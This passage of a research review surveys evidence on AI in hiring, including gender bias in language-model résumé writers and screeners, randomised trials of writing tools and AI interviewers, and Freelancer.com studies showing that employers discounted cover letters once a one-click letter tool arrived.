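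How a test signals gender may explain some of the rest, since *Automating inequality?* mainly stated it outright. When the researchers used names instead, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT 5.4 suggested higher pay for them. With gender stated, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In the occupations with the largest pay gaps, the difference reached about $186. A woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request could start negotiations with a lower figure because of this difference alone.

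Simple instructions didn't solve the problem. According to Carrasco Farré, telling the models to be gender-neutral changed little, and telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, over seven times the gap in the most male-dominated occupations. Giving the writer models detailed information about education and experience made the résumés less stereotyped, but the bias in screening remained. Applicants can therefore reduce the stereotyping by supplying these details, but they can't change how a screener responds to their gender.

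A writer model may respond to an applicant's gender even if the applicant doesn't state it. Dunham (2026) reports in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* that researchers at Johns Hopkins University found chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to language associated with women. If this also happens with job applications, the way a woman phrases her request could affect her cover letter.

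Carrasco Farré recommends testing screeners separately for each occupation, because a test of the average would miss gaps that cancel out across occupations. But if one test needs 1,100 independent pairs to detect a gap of a given size, an employer that hires for 20 occupations needs about 22,000 pairs to detect one that size in each.

### Do applications grow alike?

If many applicants use the same few models, their applications may become harder to tell apart. *ResumeGenAI*, a 2025 paper by Awasthi, Rao and Jayagopi, describes a tool that gives jobseekers feedback on their résumés. Pagan and colleagues cite it as evidence that such feedback pushes applications towards the same structure. A common structure doesn't necessarily remove information, however, because two résumés with the same headings can describe very different careers.

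In Pagan and colleagues' own experiment, all eleven writers wrote dense, formal prose, and each writer's average for positive tone was close to 0.996 on a scale that ends at 1. Letters for the same job were also much more similar to each other than letters for different jobs. Average similarity ranged from 0.68 to 0.78 within a job, depending on the writer, and from 0.46 to 0.54 across jobs.

The researchers take this difference as a sign that the models tailored the letters. It also means an employer who reads 50 of them will see much of the same content repeated. But letters written by people for the same job would share some content too, and there are no such letters for comparison, so the figures can't show that AI has made applications more alike.

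Some differences between the letters came from the models that wrote them rather than from the candidates. The Gemini models averaged fewer than seven paragraphs per letter, while GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged almost nine. In *Automating inequality?*, the wording also varied with the gender in the prompt. So applications can become more alike overall and still differ in ways unrelated to ability.

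Similar letters can still separate strong candidates from weak ones. Even when Pagan and colleagues' screeners saw only the letters, they agreed closely about which candidates were better, probably because each letter repeated facts from the candidate's CV. An employer who already has the CV learns nothing new from those facts. If *Q* is the candidate's ability and a model writes the letter *L* using only the CV and the advertisement, then for any given job

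$$I(Q;\text{CV},L)=I(Q;\text{CV}),$$

where *I* is mutual information. A letter can add to the CV only if the applicant gives the model something else to work with, such as an account of a project that the CV doesn't mention.

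## Randomised trials of writing help and AI interviews

Experiments in which models write and screen invented applications can't show whether writing help leads to hires or whether employers regret those hires, because nobody is hired. Several randomised trials have used real jobseekers, recruiters or employers instead. Who gets the tool is random, so a large difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the tool.

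### Résumé help on an online labour market

Van Inwegen and colleagues ran the largest trial of writing help, which *Management Science* published in 2025 under the names Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton. The trial covered 480,948 people who began to register in June and July 2021 on a marketplace for remote work such as design, writing and programming. Half of them, chosen at random, got a tool that checked their profile description, which serves as their résumé. The tool underlined errors and clumsy phrases and suggested replacements.

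More than half of these people never finished registering, and the platform rejected some others, leaving 194,700 to analyse. The tool did not affect who dropped out. More than 80% of those remaining were in countries where English isn't the native language, and their descriptions averaged only 70 words. Spelling improved mainly among the worse spellers.

In their first month, 3.34% of the jobseekers with the tool found work, compared with 3.09% of those without it. This 8% increase (3% to 13%) amounts to about 240 additional hires among 97,479 people. The two groups applied for the same number of jobs and asked for the same pay, so the increase probably came from how employers responded to the profiles. Those hired earned an average of $18.62 an hour with the tool and $17.17 without it, a difference of 8.4% that was not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.059).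 Because this comparison covers only people who found work, the tool may have changed who was hired rather than what any one person could earn.

Employers rated workers privately at the end of each contract. Workers who had used the tool averaged 8.84 out of 10, and the others 8.835. The signalling view predicts that employers would be disappointed, especially if they were paying more, so the nearly equal ratings support the view that the tool removed noise.

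However, the ratings are weaker evidence than they look. The additional hires were only about 7% of hires in the group with the tool, so they hardly affect its average. The true average could plausibly be as low as 8.74, and the additional hires could have lowered it that far by scoring about 1.3 points below the rest. van Inwegen and colleagues say they would probably have detected a shortfall of 0.2 standard deviations among the additional hires. But with about 3,000 people hired in each group and one rating per person, a rough calculation suggests that the smallest shortfall they would probably have detected is closer to one standard deviation.

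### When everyone has the tool

A trial that helps only some applicants can't show what happens when all of them have help, because the two groups compete for the same jobs. Suppose 10,000 people with a writing tool and 10,000 without it compete for 600 jobs. If the tool moves 12 jobs from one group to the other, the groups get 312 and 288. The first group's hiring rate is then 8% higher than the second's, although the total number of jobs hasn't changed. If everyone gets the tool, each group gets 300 again.

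van Inwegen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this displacement. They expect it to be small, because the newcomers in the trial also competed with many established workers on the platform. That is reasonable for a trial, but it doesn't apply to a tool that the established workers use too.

The tool also predates ChatGPT by more than a year, and it didn't make people's descriptions longer. The trial is therefore good evidence about proofreading but much weaker evidence about a model that writes the whole text.

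### AI drafts for employers

Two of the same researchers later tested a language model on a large online labour market, this time by giving it to employers. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (2025), Wiles and Horton offered a randomly chosen group of new employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. Employers who accepted described the job in a sentence or two, and GPT-3.5 turned this into a full advertisement. An earlier version of the paper, *More, but Worse* (2024), gives the sample as 181,962 employers who registered in June and July 2023. Three-quarters of those offered a draft took it.

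MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* reports that employers with access to an AI writing tool were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing. But each post was 15% less likely to lead to a hire. The two effects almost cancel out (1.19 × 0.85 ≈ 1.01), and the total number of hires didn't rise.

Wiles and Horton offer two explanations: the tool encouraged employers who weren't serious about hiring to post anyway, and it made serious employers' posts more generic. An employer who would have asked for four years of Python might instead ask for an experienced person with a software background. The totals don't show how much each explanation matters. If none of the additional posts had led to a hire and the others had been unaffected, the hiring rate per post would have fallen by 16% (1 − 1/1.19), close to the actual fall. If some of the additional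 posts did lead to hires, the other posts must have become less likely to lead to one. The 2024 draft gives some support to the second explanation, since it finds that posts by employers with the tool were more alike.

Without the AI writing tool, employers who spent longer on a post wrote longer ones and attracted more applicants, who could take the detail as a sign that the employer was serious. With the tool, posts were all roughly the same length, so applicants lost that sign, and the posts that employers had spent the least time on attracted more applicants. In the 2024 draft, employers with the tool received 106,565 additional applications but made no additional hires. Wiles suggests charging employers 10 cents or a dollar for each AI draft, to replace some of the effort that used to deter people from posting jobs they weren't serious about filling.

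Generic advertisements may also make applications less informative, since an applicant can't tailor a letter to requirements that the advertisement leaves out.

### Cover letters with and without ChatGPT

*Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in February 2026) reports an experiment with 137 students at two Dutch universities who were close to graduating and looking for work. In spring 2024, each student had an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The researchers gave about half of them ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, and a short lesson in using it, and blocked it for the others. Two recruiters from the company then graded each letter without knowing about the two groups.

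Access to ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.22 standard deviations, though this was significant only at the 10% level. The gain was larger for weaker letters, at about 0.32 standard deviations for those near the bottom. Letters written with ChatGPT had 39% fewer language errors per word, but they also used longer words and were harder to read. When the researchers had ChatGPT grade all the letters, it also gave higher grades to those it had helped with. This is not necessarily self-preference, because the human recruiters preferred those letters too.

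The better grades didn't clearly increase the likelihood of an interview, which the recruiters rated from 1 to 5. Abbas Nejad and colleagues' explanation is that the letters' openings and closings got better, but clarity and the applicant's motivation, which recruiters cared about most, didn't improve significantly. Students had often asked ChatGPT for help with the motivation section, but a model with little information about an applicant can't supply a personal reason for wanting the job.

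This explanation is plausible, but the sample is too small to establish it. The estimated gain for the motivation section was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for the opening, and the margin of error on each is more than 0.2. The interview result is just as uncertain. The regression coefficient for ChatGPT is 0.249 with a standard error of 0.284, so the odds of a higher interview rating change by a factor of

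$$e^{0.249}\approx 1.28,\qquad\text{with a 95\% interval from } e^{-0.31}\approx 0.73 \text{ to } e^{0.81}\approx 2.24.$$

The students with ChatGPT could therefore have had slightly worse odds than the others or more than twice as good.

### Telling recruiters who used a model

In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues had 401 recruiters from an online survey panel each grade five letters from a set of twelve. Students had written half of the twelve with ChatGPT. One group of recruiters did not know this, a second knew that some of the letters involved ChatGPT, and a third knew which ones.

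The second group also had to guess which letters were written with ChatGPT, and got 49% right, no better than chance. Recruiters in the third group didn't mark those letters down, but they graded the unaided letters higher than the second group did and were more likely to want to interview the people who wrote them. The difference was clearest among the strongest letters.

Abbas Nejad and colleagues conclude that recruiters reward people who write well without help. But suspicion may instead have lowered good writers' grades somewhat, and disclosure then restored them, which fits the results for the strongest letters at least as well. Compared with the group that knew nothing, the second group graded the strong unaided letters 0.16 standard deviations lower, and the third group graded them only 0.09 higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Either way, the result for strong letters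 depends on just four letters, two written with ChatGPT and two without, and something else about those letters could explain it.

Disclosure also has to be truthful. Recruiters who can't recognise a model's writing have no way to check whether an applicant who denies using one is telling the truth, and the applicants with the strongest letters have the most to gain from denying it.

### What the calibrated model adds

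Abbas Nejad and colleagues use a mathematical model to estimate how much these effects would reduce the output of a whole labour market. An applicant of ability *s* who writes without help sends the signal *s* + *e*, where *e* is noise. An applicant who uses a language model sends *h*(*s* + *e*), where the function *h* improves weak letters a lot and the strongest not at all. Employers can't tell which letters were written with help, so they estimate each applicant's ability from the letter and the share of applicants who use a language model. The best employers then hire the applicants with the highest estimates. Because good workers are worth more to good employers, any mistake in the ranking reduces total output.

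With *h* based on the students' results, the loss is about 0.4% of output when half of applicants use a model. It peaks at 0.8% when about 80% do, and falls to zero when everyone does. The loss disappears because *h* improves every letter without changing their ranking. Once employers know that every letter has had the same help, they can work backwards from each one to the letter the applicant would have written alone.

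This is the most optimistic answer to what an application is worth when everyone uses AI, and it depends on employers judging letters very precisely. In the calibration, *h* has a slope of 0.61, so two letters that would have been 2 points apart end up 1.22 points apart. An employer who judges letters without error can still rank them correctly, but one whose grades vary by a point or so from day to day will get the order wrong more often than before. The model also assumes that every applicant gets the same help. If help varies with which writer model applicants choose or how they use it, employers can't correct for it exactly, and some of the loss remains even when everyone uses AI.

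### Replacing the recruiter on the phone

Employers who no longer trust cover letters can interview applicants instead, but recruiters have limited time. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested whether AI can conduct these interviews at PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose between the two.

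The AI and human interviewers followed the same guide, which covered topics such as commuting, working hours, experience and career goals, and both could ask follow-up questions. The AI spoke to applicants by phone and said at the start that it was an AI. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. A human recruiter made every hiring decision, using the test scores and the interview.

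| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Difference in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 1.03 | 12% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 0.99 | 18% |
| were still there after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 0.80 | 17% |

All three differences are highly significant. Displacement is less of a concern than in the résumé trial, because the company hired everyone above a certain standard rather than filling a fixed number of places.

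Among people who started work, 82% stayed a month, whether an AI or a human had interviewed them. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that, within this group, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to stay a month, but that figure actually covers everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never turned up. The AI interviews led to more new employees, who were about as likely to stay. In a later version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired didn't decline.

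### Why the AI interviews led to more offers

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected more useful information. The median AI interview covered nine topics, compared with five for the median human interview. Recruiters ended interviews early much more often than the AI did, for example because an applicant lived too far away. However, 5% of applicants refused to continue talking to the AI, and 7% of its interviews broke down for technical reasons.

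At least two other explanations are possible. First, recruiters who conducted interviews also judged them, but recruiters judging AI interviews had not conducted them. They gave AI interviews fewer low scores, which could reflect better interviews or more lenient judging of interviews they hadn't conducted. They also gave AI interviews less weight in their decisions and relied more on the English test. Second, the AI could call people much sooner. Applicants in this business often apply to several recruiters at once, so speed alone might explain why more of those interviewed by AI turned up for work. A trial in which one recruiter interviews and another decides would separate the effect of the AI from the effect of separating interviewing from judging.

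Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended, which the paper discloses.

### Applicants' choices and reports of discrimination

Of the applicants who chose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Convenience may explain much of this, since the AI could interview them at any time, even straight after the invitation. The AI also called applicants who didn't respond in time, explained how it worked and asked them to choose, which may have swayed some towards it. Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in English compared with 3.37 for those who chose a person. An employer that offers a choice may therefore learn a little about applicants from which interviewer they pick.

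In a survey after the interviews, 3.30% of applicants interviewed by AI said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a human (*p* = 0.02). Only 14% of the people invited to the survey completed it, and the 5.98% represents about twenty people. The survey also measured how applicants felt, so it doesn't show whether men and women with the same qualifications were equally likely to get an offer. Human recruiters made that decision in both groups.

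In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews for technology jobs in the United States. The AI scored women and under-represented minorities higher than the recruiters did, and men, White applicants and Asian applicants lower. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI's scores. The study doesn't establish which scores were fairer, because the applicants weren't matched as they are in a paired test.

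The AI scores also predicted who would be in work a year later, and how senior they would be, at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. But most Fortune 100 companies use the tool, according to Avery and colleagues. If some of the applicants were hired by employers that use it, the scores could predict these outcomes partly because they influence hiring decisions.

### What an interview adds to a résumé

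In Jabarian and Henkel's trial, an AI interview replaced a human one. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested what an AI interview adds to a written application, using the recruiting platform micro1, where two of the four researchers work. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. Some recruiters then saw only résumés and an automatic score of how well each one matched the job, while others also saw a report on the interview. A hiring manager interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which recruiters had picked whom. Of the applicants picked with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those picked without it. The difference of 17.5 percentage points has an interval from about 1 to 34, so its size is very uncertain.

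In the second experiment, the AI interview was a required part of the application for a junior programming job, which attracted 34,493 applicants. Final pass rates differed by 20 points, with an interval that includes zero (−3 to 43).

The AI interview could test skills that applicants claimed on their résumés. About 21% of those who completed it in the second experiment had listed a required skill, such as JavaScript, but showed no sign of it when the AI asked. A writer model can quickly add such a skill to a résumé, but answering three follow-up questions about it is harder. The interview report was also most useful for junior applicants, whose résumés contain the least information. Using past data from the platform, Aka and colleagues measured the chance that a statistical model would rank an applicant who passed the final interview above one who failed. Adding the report raised this from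 0.62 to 0.79 for junior applicants and from 0.78 to 0.86 for more experienced ones, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

For some jobs, the interview conversation is a sample of the work. A customer service applicant who speaks clear English on the phone has demonstrated part of the job, which a well-written letter no longer does. For other jobs, an interview can mislead. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, warns that a fluent conversation may reward a communication style unrelated to doing the job well.

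### The cost to applicants

About 75% of the people micro1 invited to the AI interview never completed it. Education, experience and résumé quality explained almost none of the variation in who did. People who completed it were more likely to have a new job five months later, even if they failed it (21%, compared with 16% of those who didn't complete it). Aka and colleagues infer that those who completed it were searching harder for work. Completing the interview can therefore show interest in a job, as a tailored letter did when it took hours to write. Someone who used to send 30 applications would need 15 to 20 hours to complete 30 such interviews.

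Recorded interviews can also drive away people whom the employer wants. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned over 3,000 applicants to different kinds of interview or to none. Most of those with no interview continued with their application. Requiring applicants to record answers without an interviewer cut the share who continued by 45 percentage points, or about 53%. The most qualified applicants were among those who left, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recording. A live online interview cut the share by only 17 points, though that group had just 94 people. In a separate survey experiment, people saw recorded interviews as less fair. They also expected more competition, presumably because an employer that doesn't have to attend can invite everyone.

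### Help from a model during the interview

Applicants can also use AI during interviews, for example by reading out answers a model has written. Little is known about how often this happens. Jabarian and Henkel list reading from a script among the problems that an AI interviewer has to guard against, and micro1's report includes an automatic proctoring score. But the main results of the two trials don't separate applicants who had such help from those who didn't.

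Indirect evidence is mildly reassuring about whether many applicants fooled micro1's AI. Recruiters who relied on its reports appear to have sent better people to the hiring manager, when they should have sent worse ones if many applicants had fooled it. The 21% who couldn't back up a skill on their résumé evidently had no effective help with those questions. A human expert agreed with 96.1% of the AI's judgements about whether applicants had shown a skill, but the expert reviewed the same recordings, so a good scripted answer could have fooled both. Employers could learn more by repeating a random sample of the interviews in person and comparing the results.

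## Hiring records before and after writing tools arrived

Employers may change how they read applications when a writing tool spreads through a whole market. They have little reason to do so in a randomised trial, where only some applicants get the tool. Hiring records from before and after a tool arrived can show whether employers changed. Two teams of economists have studied such records from Freelancer.com, a marketplace where individuals and firms hire people remotely for short jobs such as building a website. Applicants name a price, called a bid, and write a short proposal, similar to a cover letter. The platform lists applicants with strong track records first.

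In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that writes a cover letter in one click, using the job post and the member's profile. Employers can't see who used it.

### Scoring how well a letter fits a job

Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, which attracted 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. To measure tailoring, they used Llama 4 Maverick, a language model from Meta, to compare each letter with its job post and score it 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions.

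Five of the questions are about the particular job. They ask whether the applicant has read the details, avoided boilerplate, understood the goal, understood the difficulty, and offered a plan or a useful question. The other four cover skills, experience, English and tone. If *c*<sub>i</sub> are the five job-specific answers and *g*<sub>k</sub> the four general ones, the score is

$$s=\frac{18}{28}\left(2\sum_{i=1}^{5}c_i+\sum_{k=1}^{4}g_k\right),$$

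which runs from 0 to 18 and counts the job-specific answers double. A letter that is more than 96% identical to another by the same person gets zero for all five of them.

One employer wanted an online shop where customers could design their own blankets. An applicant who spent 33 seconds on the application mostly listed programming skills and scored 6. Another spent 2 minutes and 11 seconds, mentioned the colours, text and photos that customers would choose, and scored 14.79. After the platform introduced its writing tool, an applicant for a different job used it, spent 31 seconds, and also scored 14.79.

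On a small sample, Llama's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. But if Llama overrates text written by models, its score became a worse measure of tailoring once such text was common. The link between the score and hiring could then have weakened even if employers valued tailoring as much as before.

### What a good letter was worth

Galdin and Silbert estimated how an applicant's chance of getting the job depended on the score, the bid, the applicant's reputation on the platform and other things the employer could see. They compared the effects of the score and the bid to estimate the value of tailoring in dollars. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a score one standard deviation higher helped an applicant as much as bidding $25.67 less, when the average bid was about $149. From late March 2024, it helped as much as bidding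 $14.85 less.

The table compares estimates for the two periods, all based on real applications and hiring decisions. The row on time spent is calculated from the published coefficients.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a reputation one standard deviation better | $27.96 | $46.24 |
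| Change in score when the same person spends twice as long | +0.43 | +0.35 without the platform's tool, −0.24 with it |
| Change in the chance of a five-star finish per extra point of score | +1.7 percentage points | about 0 |

After language models arrived, the value employers placed on tailored applications was $14.85, which is 58% of the earlier value and clearly different from zero. The abstract's claim that employers would pay for them before language models "but not after" is therefore too strong. The value of each additional point fell further, from about $9.20 to $3.30, but scores also became more spread out.

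Before writing tools arrived, employers had good reason to value tailored letters. People who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters, and those with more tailored letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Standing out didn't take much effort, since half of the applicants applied less than 42 seconds after opening the job post.

In 2024, people who had spent longer on their application were still more likely to get five stars if hired. Among applications with the same tailoring score, doubling the time was associated with a chance about 3 percentage points higher, both before and after writing tools arrived. But employers could no longer use the score to tell who would do well. Letters from the platform's tool averaged 11.9 points, and those that took the longest scored somewhat lower than the quick ones.

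These completion figures cover only applicants who were hired. Someone hired despite a poor letter probably has another strength that the employer noticed, so the figures may understate how informative letters were. The 2024 estimate is based on 1,659 hires and has a margin of error of about half a percentage point per point of score. A weak link between letter scores and completion could therefore remain, but not one as strong as before.

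### Where the 19% comes from

The study's best-known result, which comes from a simulation, is that employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often when letters no longer carry information. Tuck School of Business explains that the researchers needed a simulation because AI may have changed the market in other ways too, for example by doing some of the coding itself.

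In their model, a worker chooses a bid *b* and an amount of effort *e* to maximise

$$P(b,e)\,(b-c)-\frac{e^2}{2\exp(a)},$$

where *P* is the chance of getting the job, *c* is the least the worker would accept for doing it, and *a* is ability. Effort costs able workers less, as in Spence's model. At the best choice, a little more effort costs exactly as much as it brings in:

$$\frac{e}{\exp(a)}=\frac{\partial P}{\partial e}\,(b-c).$$

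Galdin and Silbert estimate *P* from past hiring decisions and work out *c* from the worker's bid. They measure *e* by the time spent, which leaves *a* as the only unknown. Suppose two workers would gain equally from a little more effort, but one stops after a minute and the other after two. Galdin and Silbert infer that effort is easier for the second worker, who must therefore be more able. By their estimates, employers would pay about $10 more for that difference in ability.

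The researchers infer applicants' ability from how they apply, without examining their code. The inference has some support, since estimated ability predicts who finishes a job with a five-star rating, even among people with equally good letters. The researchers also correct for differences in writing speed. But someone who spends longer applying because they badly want the job would also appear more able.

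The simulation then assumes that writing takes no effort, so employers learn nothing from letters. Workers compete only on price, and employers judge them by country, reputation and how soon they applied. These features explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Able workers also tend to need higher pay, so they are hired less often when price matters more. The average winning bid falls by 5%, from $108 to $103. Workers as a group are 4% worse off. Employers gain less than 1%, because lower prices make up for weaker hires.

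The researchers estimated this model only on records from before ChatGPT, and the 19% describes an extreme case rather than what happened afterwards. Real letters still had more than half their value in 2024. In the records, the share of jobs that led to a hire was 3% lower after ChatGPT than before, and the completion rate was 1% lower. Language models may have helped weaker coders finish their work, which would hide a fall in the ability of those hired, but the records show no obvious collapse in the quality of hiring.

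### The launch of the platform's letter tool

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, revised November 2026) focuses on the eight months around the tool's launch and uses 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing.

The measure of tailoring counts the words a letter shares with the job post and gives more weight to unusual ones. A word that appears in *n* of *N* texts gets the weight log(*N*/(1 + *n*)). If "website" appears in 499 of 1,000 texts and "blanket" in 9, their weights are 0.69 and 4.6, so "blanket" counts more than six times as much. The score is the cosine similarity of the two weighted word lists, from 0 to 1. Because it is based on word counts, it can't be biased towards a model's prose style, but repeating the job post raises it. One letter that ends "Plz chat now bro!" scored 0.339, almost as high as a much longer and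 more polished AI letter at 0.354.

To estimate the tool's effect, the researchers compared 3,853 members who had access with 14,395 who didn't. The groups differed from the start, because people on expensive plans apply for far more jobs. A difference-in-differences comparison therefore looks at how much each group changed:

$$\text{effect}=(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{access}}-(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{no access}}.$$

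If tailoring rose by 0.03 in the first group and 0.01 in the second, for example, the estimated effect would be 0.02. This estimate assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the tool. That assumption is riskier because OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks before the launch, and people on expensive plans may also have been quicker to use GPT-4. The researchers allow for such a difference but assume that it had stopped growing by the launch.

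Access to the writing tool raised tailoring by 0.021, or 19% of its earlier average. Many people with access rarely used it, and the estimated effect of using it for a letter is much larger, at 0.18. People whose earlier letters were generic gained most from access. Those whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average gained about half the average amount.

Access also appeared to raise the chance of a callback, which on this platform means a private chat with the employer. The chance rose by 0.38 percentage points from 7.37%, a relative increase of about 5%. The first version of *Signaling in the Age of AI*, from September 2025, said that access "raised callback likelihoods", but the revision calls the evidence only suggestive. The effect on tailoring holds even if the two groups' trends diverged after the launch by 38% more than they ever had before it, but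 the effect on callbacks doesn't hold if the trends differed even slightly.

Applicants barely edited most of the letters they wrote with the tool, sending more than three-quarters of them within a minute. People who had written good letters before they had the tool tended to edit for longer. When the same person spent about three minutes longer on a draft, their chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the average chance was 0.44%. But people may spend longer on drafts for the jobs that suit them best, so the records can't show whether the editing itself helped.

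### Employers discount all letters

Before the launch, a letter that scored 0.2 higher for tailoring had a callback chance about 0.73 percentage points higher, among applicants with the same bid and reputation. Afterwards, the difference was only 0.35 points. The revised study calls this a 52% fall in the "correlation" between tailoring and callbacks (51% in an earlier version), though it is actually a fall in the slope of a regression line. For job offers, the slope fell to zero.

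The slope fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Employers could have caused the first drop by spotting the tool's letters and ignoring them, but that wouldn't explain the second. People who wrote their own letters lost part of their advantage because employers couldn't be sure that they had. Some applicants who didn't use the platform's tool may have used ChatGPT, so the 36% may include letters written with AI.

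The slope fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the platform in the months before the launch, and by 29% among other employers. Experienced employers knew what applications used to look like, so they may have noticed the change more easily.

Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Judd Kessler as saying of this study that "employers stopped relying on cover letters in their hiring decisions". That fits the study's result for job offers, but tailored letters still helped applicants get callbacks.

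### Why people use a tool that devalues letters

Each applicant can gain from using the tool even though it makes letters less valuable to everyone. The tool raises a letter's score by about 0.18. If the slopes reflect how employers respond to tailoring, that increase would have raised the callback rate by 0.65 percentage points before the launch, and still raises it by 0.31 points after employers have discounted letters. An applicant who refuses to use the tool misses out on those 0.31 points, and employers discount their letter anyway. For someone who already wrote letters that scored 0.18 above the rest, the callback advantage falls from 0.65 points to 0.31.

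Competition cancels most of what remains. Members with access sent about 85% of all applications after the launch, and the share of jobs with at least one callback didn't change. Suppose the total number of callbacks was fixed, and that access gave each application a boost of 0.38 points while competition from other people's boosted applications cost every application the same amount, *L*. The gains and losses must then add up to zero:

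$$0.85\,(0.38-L)-0.15\,L=0,\qquad\text{so } L=0.85\times0.38\approx0.32.$$

People with access end up only 0.06 points better off than before, while people without it end up 0.32 points worse off. Someone deciding whether to pay for access would still be right to expect to end up 0.38 points better off with it than without it.

### Past reviews and people without any

As tailoring lost value, employers paid more attention to reputation, which on this platform combines the number and quality of past reviews. Cui and colleagues found that the link between reputation and callbacks became 22% stronger after the launch, with no clear change for offers. Galdin and Silbert estimated a larger shift over a longer period, with the value of a one-standard-deviation improvement in reputation rising from about $28 to $46.

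Employers may have called back more applicants with strong reputations without deciding to trust reviews more. The platform puts those applicants at the top of the list, so an employer who got tired of similar letters and stopped reading sooner would also call back more of them. Either way, people near the bottom of the list are worse off.

Before ChatGPT, an applicant whose reputation was one standard deviation below a rival's could make up 92% of the difference with a letter one standard deviation better ($25.67 out of $27.96). By 2024, such a letter made up only 32% of it ($14.85 out of $46.24). The applicant had to make up the rest with a lower bid or something else the employer valued.

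More than a quarter of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's model have a negative *c*, which means they would pay to be hired. The researchers think this is because a first job brings reviews that help win later jobs. If reviews come to matter more, newcomers, who have none, will have even more reason to work at a loss, and those who can't afford to may never get a first job.

In the simulation without informative letters, employers hire people with no previous jobs on the platform 6.7% less often and people with high reputations 2.2% more often. Newcomers as a group lose less than the ablest workers because weak newcomers, whose letters used to reveal their low ability, gain.

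The actual records are less gloomy in one respect, because employers evidently kept looking at newcomers' applications after ChatGPT arrived. Newcomers' share of all applications rose from 12.5% before ChatGPT to 20.7% afterwards. Their share of the applications that employers probably looked at, judging by clicks, list position and time of arrival, rose from 8% to 15%. The published figures don't show how many newcomers employers hired.

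Galdin suggests to the Tuck School of Business that employers could pay someone to do the first 10% of a job before committing to the rest. A newcomer with no reviews can pass this test. It suits coding better than jobs that are hard to split up, and on a $100 job the trial would pay only $10.

### Other explanations and other labour markets

The two studies agree, but they are not independent, because both use the same platform, cover the launch of the same tool, and include some of the same kinds of job. Their agreement mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on how researchers measure tailoring.

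Galdin and Silbert's before-and-after comparison spans more than three years, and much else changed in that time. The average number of applications per job more than doubled, from 29 to 63, and the average job post grew from 93 words to 130, perhaps because employers were using AI too. An employer with 63 applications may skim them, and tailoring would then count for less even if letters were as informative as ever. But skimming can't easily explain why tailoring stopped predicting whether the work got finished, because that depends on how people did after they were hired.

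Slow changes of this kind are less likely to have affected the shorter study. The slope fell within a month of the launch, while bids, pay and the number of jobs held steady. But the 52% figure has no comparison group, since every employer on the platform received letters from the tool. GPT-4 or news about AI could have caused part of the fall.

The loss could be larger or smaller for ordinary jobs than for these. Someone hiring for a salaried job usually has a CV and can hold interviews, so a letter matters less. But few employers can look up dozens of reviews of an applicant's earlier work. Cui and colleagues expect worse effects where such evidence is scarce, as it is for first-time job seekers. The platform also limits how many applications each member can send, which most labour markets don't.

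Screening accuracy fell only modestly in the experiments from *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, but the employers and investors who took part had no time to learn from experience and change what they looked for.

Most employers in the Freelancer.com records appear to have read the letters themselves, and the platform's ranking ignored what the letters said. Within weeks, they gave less weight to tailoring without anyone telling them to. A language model used as a screener won't make that adjustment on its own, because its responses stay much the same until someone changes the model or its instructions. In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, letters that resembled the advertisement got the highest scores when screeners saw nothing else, even though models had written every letter. An employer that replaces human readers with such a screener could therefore start rewarding tailoring again after those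 readers had learned to discount it.

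## Screening systems in use and the rules that govern them

Large companies, unlike most employers on Freelancer.com, often use a vendor's software for the first round of screening, and vendors seldom let outsiders see the results. Pymetrics, which screened applicants with online games, is an exception. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4.2 million applications that pymetrics scored between December 2018 and December 2022. Under its agreement with the researchers, the company could not edit or veto the findings. The applications came from 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, most of which had annual revenue of at least $5 billion.

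### Screening by games

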